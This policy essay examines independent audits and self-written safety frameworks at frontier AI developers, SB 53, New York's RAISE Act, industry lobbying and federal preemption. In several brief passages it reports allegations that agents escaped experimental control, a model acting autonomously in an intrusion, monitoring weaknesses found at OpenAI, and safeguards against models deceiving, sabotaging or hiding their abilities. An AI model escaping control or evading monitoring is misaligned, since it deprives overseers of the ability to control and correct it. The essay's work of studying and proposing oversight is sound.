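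Readers can't check much of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic says it removed confidential details that might help rivals progress faster. METR could give its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

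Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety framework, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could also show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. Both reasons may be true, but because both favor redaction, an outsider can't tell which redactions Anthropic would have made if only safety were at stake.

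The other document compared Anthropic's public claims with what the company knew. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, according to Brinsa. In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly below two but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

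In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Little can be inferred from the resemblance between Anthropic's figure of 1.97, just under a line at 2, and the false readings just under Gujarat's pollution limits. Repeated measurements in Gujarat showed that many readings were false, whereas Anthropic's estimate was uncertain and the company gave METR a more candid version than the one it published. METR established that the public report was misleading on this point, but did not establish that anyone intended it to mislead.

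In May 2026, METR (2026) had already found that the equivalent part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey with too small a sample and badly framed questions. METR has thus published such findings twice about a company that gives it access, so it is evidently not behaving like the average auditor in Gujarat. Its funding may partly explain this, since it had no fee to lose.

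The same can't be assumed of other developers or evaluators. Anthropic invited the review, and a company with more to hide might not have. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess how AI agents might misbehave inside the company. The August report also stood uncorrected for more than two months before the November review, which is a long time for a report on how fast the models are improving.

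### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and rechecks

The Gujarat package could be adapted to frontier AI, roughly as follows:

| Part | In Gujarat | For frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | At random from certified firms | By an authority, from an approved list |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central pool | Fee from a levy on all large developers |
| Rechecks | A second team repeated 20% of readings | A second team repeats a random share of tests |
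| Pay for accuracy | Depended on the rechecks | Could depend on finding faults that the authority planted |

Random assignment matters because it stops auditors from winning future work by writing lenient reports. But with only a handful of qualified evaluators, a lottery might give a biological weapons assessment to a team of software specialists. An authority could prevent the same problem by choosing the auditor itself, provided the developer had no say beyond objecting to a specific conflict of interest.

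The audits should be affordable. Twenty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year per developer, or 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales. Teams of that size for five developers would cost $50 million a year, less than METR raised in half a year. A levy would also address a problem raised by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who told CNBC that evaluators lack a viable business model. Donations have let METR avoid taking fees from developers, but donors can lose interest, and annual audits required by law need steadier funding.

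Rechecks may work better for AI than for pollution. Smoke disperses, and a factory's emissions change from one week to the next. A developer can store an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same test on it months later. Answers vary somewhat from run to run, so the team would have to repeat the test often enough to distinguish a false report from chance. If it rechecked a random 20% of results, the chance of catching an auditor who had falsified n of them would be

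1 − 0.8^n,

assuming that a recheck always reveals a false result. That is 49% for three false results and 89% for ten. Rechecks would not reveal a danger that both teams failed to test for.

Planted flaws could address that weakness. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An authority could give auditors a model with a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to disable monitoring in certain situations, and pay more to those who found it. Auditors might become good at finding planted flaws and miss natural ones, so the authority would have to keep changing the exercise.

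Auditors also need access to the evidence. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish their assessments promptly, and that evaluators disclose any redactions and limits on their access. In October 2026 METR reported that three weeks inside OpenAI had allowed one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to find several new weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its AI agents. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much confidence they justify, from a limited review up to continuous checks that could withstand deception by the company. A law could specify the grade it requires, so that a developer could not comply by giving an auditor a brief look at its documents.

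Most of these changes would need legislation, because under a voluntary scheme a developer can decline an assigned auditor it dislikes. Some proposals would go further and license private bodies to act as regulators.

### Expertise, secrets and security

Scarce expertise is the most serious obstacle to independent audits. Gujarat's auditors used standard chemistry, as did the engineering colleges that checked them. By contrast, few people outside the developers know how to assess a frontier model, and many of those people have worked with the developers' staff or share offices with them. Strict rules on independence could exclude the people best able to audit the models.

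But the knowledge gap is also a reason to build outside expertise, because the FAA's dependence on Boeing's engineers made it harder for the agency to notice what they left out. A law could start with the existing evaluators, requiring them to disclose personal ties to developers and to keep anyone with close ties off the audit team. Steady fees would then let them train more people. Until they had enough staff to audit dozens of developers well, it would be more useful to audit only a few.

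Trade secrets justify keeping some findings from the public, but not from every authority. An auditor could publish a redacted report and send the full version to a public body bound to secrecy. If the auditor disputed a redaction, that body could read the passage and decide whether it should stay hidden. Under Anthropic's present terms, METR can object in public, but its readers can't see the disputed passage to judge who is right. Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena the full November report, a slower way to reach the same result. A public body can leak too, and every extra reader of a document about how to speed up AI research adds to the risk McCandlish described.

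Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up substantial credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator that held several developers' secrets would be a more attractive target than METR.

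Auditors can reduce this danger by working on the developer's own computers, as METR's team at Anthropic does, so that sensitive data stays there. The developer may then be able to see which files the auditors open and guess what they suspect. An audit contract could let the developer's security staff use records of which files the auditors opened to investigate a suspected theft, and forbid anyone else in the company to read those records.

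## Safety rules that developers write for themselves

An auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard, and under the state AI laws the developer writes most of that standard itself, in its safety framework. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

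### How a promise becomes binding

Before 2026, a developer that broke its framework risked little beyond damage to its reputation. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can now seek a fine if a large developer breaks its framework or misstates its compliance. The National Law Review notes that nobody else can sue over such a breach, so customers and campaign groups cannot enforce a framework themselves.

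SB 53 doesn't necessarily bind a company to everything it has promised. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements, but it also kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) still describes as voluntary. A developer can therefore put modest promises in the document that is legally enforceable and more ambitious ones in the other, although a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is punishable wherever it appears.

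Other laws can also make promises binding. OpenAI needed the consent of the California and Delaware attorneys general to restructure, and they obtained 20 concessions in return. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity in decisions about safety and security. Consumer law punishes deceptive statements whether or not they appear in a framework. California alleges in a November 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, the Associated Press reported. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

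### Why let developers write the rules

The main argument for this approach is that officials don't know enough to write detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, says that acting too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A law that requires companies to explain and disclose their own practices produces evidence for better rules later. It also lets a company respond to a new danger without waiting for a legislature. Google DeepMind, for example, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

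Published promises also let outsiders compare companies. METR counted how many of the 12 frameworks contained each of several elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
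| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies promised safeguards, but four gave no conditions for halting development and five made no promise to test for a model's full abilities. Those two commitments can be expensive, since testing could reveal a reason to stop a project and halting conditions could require the company to stop it. The count includes any promise that is present, whether vague or precise.

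The wording of these rules varies. In the excerpts METR collected, Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, and xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize". An outsider would struggle to prove that xAI had broken a promise worded like that. But xAI relies more than most developers on numerical test scores, which are easier to check than a company's judgment. The EU's Code of Practice limits vagueness by requiring signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

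### The incentive to promise less

A penalty for broken promises can lead a company to make fewer of them. Suppose a developer is considering a promise to add a safeguard if a model passes a certain test. The promise is worth v to the developer because it reassures customers and officials. The safeguard costs k, and q is the chance that a model will trigger it. If that happens, the developer can pay for the safeguard or break the promise, which costs p(F + L) on average, as in the deterrence condition. A developer moved only by cost would choose the cheaper option, so it makes the promise if

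v > q × min(k, p(F + L)),

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose the promise is worth $30 million, the safeguard costs $200 million, and there is a 50% chance of a trigger. The authority would detect half of all breaches, and a detected breach would cost the developer the fine plus $100 million in lost business.

| Fine | Average cost of breaking the promise | Cheaper choice if triggered | Average cost of having promised | Does it promise? |
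|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | Break it | $25 million | Yes |
| $1 million | $50.5 million | Break it | $25.25 million | Yes |
| $80 million | $90 million | Break it | $45 million | No |
| $400 million | $250 million | Keep it | $100 million | No |

California's maximum fine for one violation changes almost nothing here. If the fine were $80 million, the developer would drop a promise it would have broken anyway, which would make its framework more accurate but its models no safer. If the fine were $400 million, the developer would keep the promise once made, so it wouldn't make it unless the promise was worth more than $100 million to it.

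The developer could instead word the trigger more narrowly. If this reduced the chance of a trigger from 50% to 10%, the promise would cost only $20 million on average, even with a $400 million fine, and the developer would publish it. Most readers would not notice the difference.

Developers can also avoid a commitment by amending their framework. A developer that withdraws a promise before any model triggers it gets the benefit of having made the promise without paying for the safeguard. SB 53 gives the developer 30 days to publish a material change, so the public could learn of a weaker standard after the release it affected. Lawmakers could require notice before a weaker standard takes effect, while letting companies strengthen their frameworks immediately.

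A company may also have good reasons to revise its framework. Tests become obsolete, and a safeguard that seemed necessary in 2023 may turn out to be useless. A legislature could reduce the temptation to promise little by setting a minimum standard for each topic, but it would then need some of the technical knowledge it lacked, which is why it relied on frameworks.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

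The first public dispute over a framework under SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. In the system card, a report published with the release, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

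OpenAI added safeguards against people who might use the model for attacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have them in place before the release, and accused it of breaking a promise that was now legally binding.

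OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown this ability in tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the report released with the model.

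The disagreement was therefore about both what the framework required and whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the framework's text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

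OpenAI handled uncertainty about two risks differently. It added cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out high risk. It also couldn't measure autonomy definitively, but in that case it relied on the available tests and didn't add safeguards. That may have been a reasonable technical judgment, but it shows how much discretion a company keeps when it writes the rule, chooses the test and interprets both.

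Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to read ambiguous laws that impose penalties in the defendant's favour. A framework under SB 53 resembles both, because the developer writes it and can be penalised for breaking it. Vague drafting would protect a developer if judges read the framework in its favour, but developers would have a reason to write clearly if judges read ambiguities against them. OpenAI could have avoided the question by amending its framework before the release, as the Midas Project said it should have.

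In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has since announced no finding about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the allegation about the model remains unproven. The office's public actions against OpenAI concern the Hugging Face intrusion and other cybersecurity incidents, although it said in September that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

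### How the frameworks have changed

In 2025 OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about the risk of AI models manipulating people. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks its safety framework tracks, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list. A model that could manipulate people on a large scale would now create different obligations under each company's rules.

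Anthropic has made the largest changes. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard that its more capable models would have to meet, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic announced the amendment, and the timing alone doesn't establish why it made it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, was a larger revision. Under the earlier policy, Semafor reported, Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The new version dropped that pledge. Two months earlier, METR had counted Anthropic among the eight companies that had conditions for halting development.

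Anthropic defended the change by pointing to its competitors. In a passage of the policy that *PC Gamer* quoted, the company argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

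GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The company also added regular reports on the overall danger from its models and a detailed list of nonbinding safety goals. Some of the most expensive measures became recommendations for the whole industry, including RAND Security Level 4, a standard designed to protect model weights from most attacks by state-backed hackers.

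Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would rely on arguments it considered reasonable. He still thought withdrawing a promise openly was more honest than quietly breaking it later or changing it just before a release. That is a fair defence of how Anthropic made the change, but it doesn't replace the lost commitment. Anthropic has kept changing the policy since, with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) taking effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. An auditor would have to establish which version applied on the day of each decision.

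All three companies have allowed for the possibility that rivals will be less careful:

| Document | How rivals' conduct can affect it |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | The company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
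| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Some measures are recommendations for the whole industry; Anthropic will match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar |

OpenAI's clause lets it weaken a requirement only after it confirms that the risks have changed, announces the adjustment and judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's newer clause can also raise standards, because it requires Anthropic to adopt a better safeguard if a competitor finds one at a similar cost.

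Such clauses have a sound economic rationale. In the earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test their models, each gained $30 million if both tested but lost $160 million if it tested alone. A promise to test only if the rival does too would protect a developer from that loss. Such promises work only if each company can see what the other is doing, which is rarely possible with safeguards inside a laboratory. The clauses also give the least careful developer more influence, because if three companies may each relax their safeguards to match a fourth, the fourth company's carelessness can lower the standard at all four.

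### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. It said it based the judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had published an estimate that progress at the company had roughly doubled.

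The statement counts in favour of self-written rules. Anthropic announced that it had crossed a threshold when it could have argued that the evidence was still uncertain, and it did so in a document for investors, where a misleading claim can lead to lawsuits. But the company also decided when its expectations were strong enough to count, and an outsider with the same figures might have chosen an earlier or later date.

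Crossing the line also has different consequences than it would have had a year earlier. The May 2025 version had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress and required security that could protect the model's weights from hostile states. According to GovAI, the February 2026 revision turned security of about that level into a recommendation to the industry. The revision came almost nine months before the announcement, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic was trying to escape this particular duty. But it shows that a developer can keep a threshold while greatly weakening the obligation attached to it.

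### How well companies keep voluntary promises

The most detailed study of compliance covers the commitments that AI companies made to the White House. Seven companies signed the eight commitments in July 2023, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

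Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke each commitment into specific actions and looked for public evidence that each company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% of the available points, while the average for all 16 companies was only a little over half. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven scored zero on it, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

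A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero could still have strong security. Some secrecy is sensible, because describing its defences in full would help thieves. But a company can publish an outside auditor's certificate without revealing how its systems work. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept its promises.

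The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures disclosure more broadly. It gives developers one point for each item they disclose from a list of 100, such as where their training data came from, how much computation they used and how they monitor their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, published that December. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computation and the effects of their models after release.

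The fall overstates the change in behaviour, because in 2025 the researchers added new and sometimes harder questions and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. IBM's 95 is probably more useful, because it shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value such information, and it isn't competing to build the most capable model. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including the leading American developers, scored near the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

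Both studies cover the period before SB 53 took effect, so they measure what companies do when a broken promise carries no specific penalty. Repeating them in 2027 would show whether the law has made a difference, at least in what companies disclose.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Companies promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and communication with the public.

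For more than a decade after it began, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on members to assess themselves, with no compulsory outside checks and no explicit penalty for falling short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. Members tended to pollute more than non-members of similar size and business when they joined, and they then reduced their emissions more slowly.

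Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. One plausible explanation is that members shared in the industry's good reputation regardless of their own conduct, which reduced the pressure on them to clean up. Membership was not random, so unmeasured differences between the companies could still account for part of the result.

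*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found a much better result for accidents, estimating that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by roughly two thirds. A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which can destroy its plant and kill its workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A shared code may help a company do what already benefits it, but it is much less likely to make the company pay to protect other people.

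If that explanation is right, developers' frameworks should work best against failures that drive customers away and worst against harms to outsiders that nobody can trace to a particular model. The trade association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, which addressed one of the programme's main weaknesses.

### INPO and the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators created a stricter system after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, some from other operators, to each plant about every two years. The teams watch the staff at work for a week or more, compare what they see with the industry's best practice and give the plant a grade.

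Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why operators took these grades seriously. INPO's leaders revealed them at a private meeting of all the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among peers who knew its grade. A poor grade also raised the plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's own insurer used INPO's assessments. Operators cared about one another's performance because a second serious accident could have led the public to reject nuclear power. Federal law also requires all of them to contribute to compensation if one accident exhausts the responsible plant's insurance.

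But peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the government regulator behind it, which could close a plant that ignored its peers.

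The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000, which is a reasonable measure of how smoothly a plant runs. INPO was only partly responsible for the improvement, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor, which neither INPO nor the commission had noticed.

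The two industry programmes differed mainly in what happened to a member that performed badly:

| | Responsible Care before outside certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who assessed members | The members themselves | Visiting teams, including staff from other operators |
| Who learned of a poor result | Mainly the company itself | Every other chief executive, the insurer and the regulator |
| Cost of a poor result | Little | Embarrassment, higher premiums and possible action by the regulator |
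| Effect of one member's disaster on the others | Damaged reputation | Damaged reputation, a share of the compensation and possibly the end of the industry |

SB 53 is stronger than early Responsible Care because frameworks are public and the state can punish a breach. It is weaker than INPO in one important respect, since it does not require experienced outsiders to visit a developer and check whether it follows its framework. Annual audits in Illinois will partly fill that gap from 2028. INPO keeps its grades from the public, which encourages plant staff to be candid. This secrecy works because a regulator with its own inspectors can act on what it learns, and California has no such inspectors for AI.

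Competition makes INPO hard for AI developers to copy. In 1979 most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they could teach one another to run reactors without losing customers. A frontier developer that let a rival's engineers watch its training runs might lose its lead. The visiting teams would therefore probably have to come from independent organisations such as METR, and developers would go without much of the expertise that made INPO's visits useful.

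Congress could more easily copy the shared liability. If a catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer could pay, the others would have to contribute, giving each a financial reason to insist that its rivals were careful. Five developers contributing up to $50 billion each would provide up to $250 billion, which is only a quarter of the cost of the $1 trillion accident in the earlier example but two and a half times what the single $100 billion developer could pay. A careful company would object to paying for a reckless one, but the arrangement would be fairer if, as in nuclear insurance, companies with poor safety records paid more.

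## Lobbying over the rules and over who may make them

A developer can also reduce scrutiny before any rule exists. It can oppose a bill, or accept it but ask lawmakers to remove the expensive parts. It can offer voluntary standards as a substitute, or try to move the decision to a level of government that will probably demand less. All of this is lawful, and lawmakers need to hear what a rule would cost and whether it would work.

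The returns on lobbying can be large. If a law would cost one developer $200 million a year for five years, a campaign that reduced its chance of passing by 10 percentage points would be worth $100 million to that developer. If the same law would spare the public $5 billion of harm, the benefit would be about $38 for each of roughly 130 million American households, which is too little for any one of them to hire a lobbyist.

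### Regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that a small industry with a lot at stake organises more easily than millions of voters who each have little at stake. He concluded that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the federal board that controlled American airlines, which had not let in a new major carrier since 1938. Regulatory capture is the usual name for this outcome, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

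Regulatory capture is an easy accusation to make, since any law that a company likes can look captured. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argued that accusers should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Firms can capture regulation to keep competitors out, but Carpenter also described a "corrosive" form of capture, in which they weaken it. Critics accuse AI developers of both forms.

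### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed it the next month. The narrower SB 53 became law a year later, after losing several provisions of its own:

| | SB 1047 as passed | Earlier drafts of SB 53 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
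| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, more for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |
| Size test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| Theft of a model | Reportable if it raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |

ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024, before the veto, at the urging of tech companies. Anthropic had proposed many of the changes, which dropped a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Dario Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge.

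OpenAI still opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow progress and that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, also objected. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened too, an unusual move on a state bill according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

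KQED reported that industry insiders on both sides, along with Hollywood celebrities, lobbied the governor's office heavily. Newsom said he objected to the bill because it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested to KQED that state officials who couldn't judge the technical arguments may have found a veto the safer choice. If so, the companies' advantage in expertise mattered as much as their money.

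After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and in July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow their advice. A California State Assembly analysis says the audits were meant to carry out the group's recommendation on outside assessment, and that the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow. Wiener had by then given up on liability. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he ended one message about the amendments with "No liability".

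The final version of California's AI safety law dropped the audits and the $10 million fines and let companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports, according to the San Francisco Public Press. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that lawmakers let companies disclose less detailed information partly at the industry's request. The evidence links the removal of the audits to the industry in general, not to a particular company. Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes when the San Francisco Public Press asked him that November.

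Losing the audits probably mattered more than reducing the fine. The developer in the earlier example saves $200 million by breaking a rule and would lose $1.4 billion in business if caught. Cutting its fine from $10 million to $1 million raises the detection probability needed to deter it only from 14.2% to 14.3%. An annual audit could have raised the actual probability by much more. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that without an audit, catching a company that broke its safety promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

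The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The advice of the governor's own experts offers a measure of the public interest, and the bill moved away from that advice on outside assessment in a direction that companies favoured. But fear of a second veto could explain the same changes. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), so Wiener did not need to weaken it to win over the legislature, but he did need the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. The final law also imposes duties on companies that previously had none, which would be unlikely if the industry had controlled the process.

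Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. SB 1047 probably came closer to doing so than SB 53. It would have required a developer to report a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did.

### New York's RAISE Act

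New York also weakened its bill before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law drops the ban and cuts the fines to a tenth of those amounts, but keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

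Governor Hochul made these changes a condition of signing, but that doesn't establish who persuaded her. The largest developers already had to follow similar terms in California, so New York's law added little to their costs.

### Who may make the rules

Preemption is a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. It attracts companies that dislike state rules because one victory in Washington could replace fifty separate fights. Two profiles, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), trace most of the recent attempts:

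| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 against "onerous" state AI laws | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | A proposal to Congress |
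| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year freeze on state laws | Not enacted; the same two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | Proposed, not a statute |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on developers in three areas | Under revision to protect stricter state laws |

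Republican lawmakers had also tried to revive preemption in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump signed the executive order three weeks later, on 11 December. Because a president cannot cancel a state statute, the order relies on lawsuits and money. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

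Federal pressure can influence a state even when no court has ruled. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In May, Colorado replaced an AI law that xAI and the Justice Department had challenged in court. Colorado's law concerned uses of AI more broadly, so the change is weak evidence of whether California would retreat, and the legislature may have had other reasons for it.

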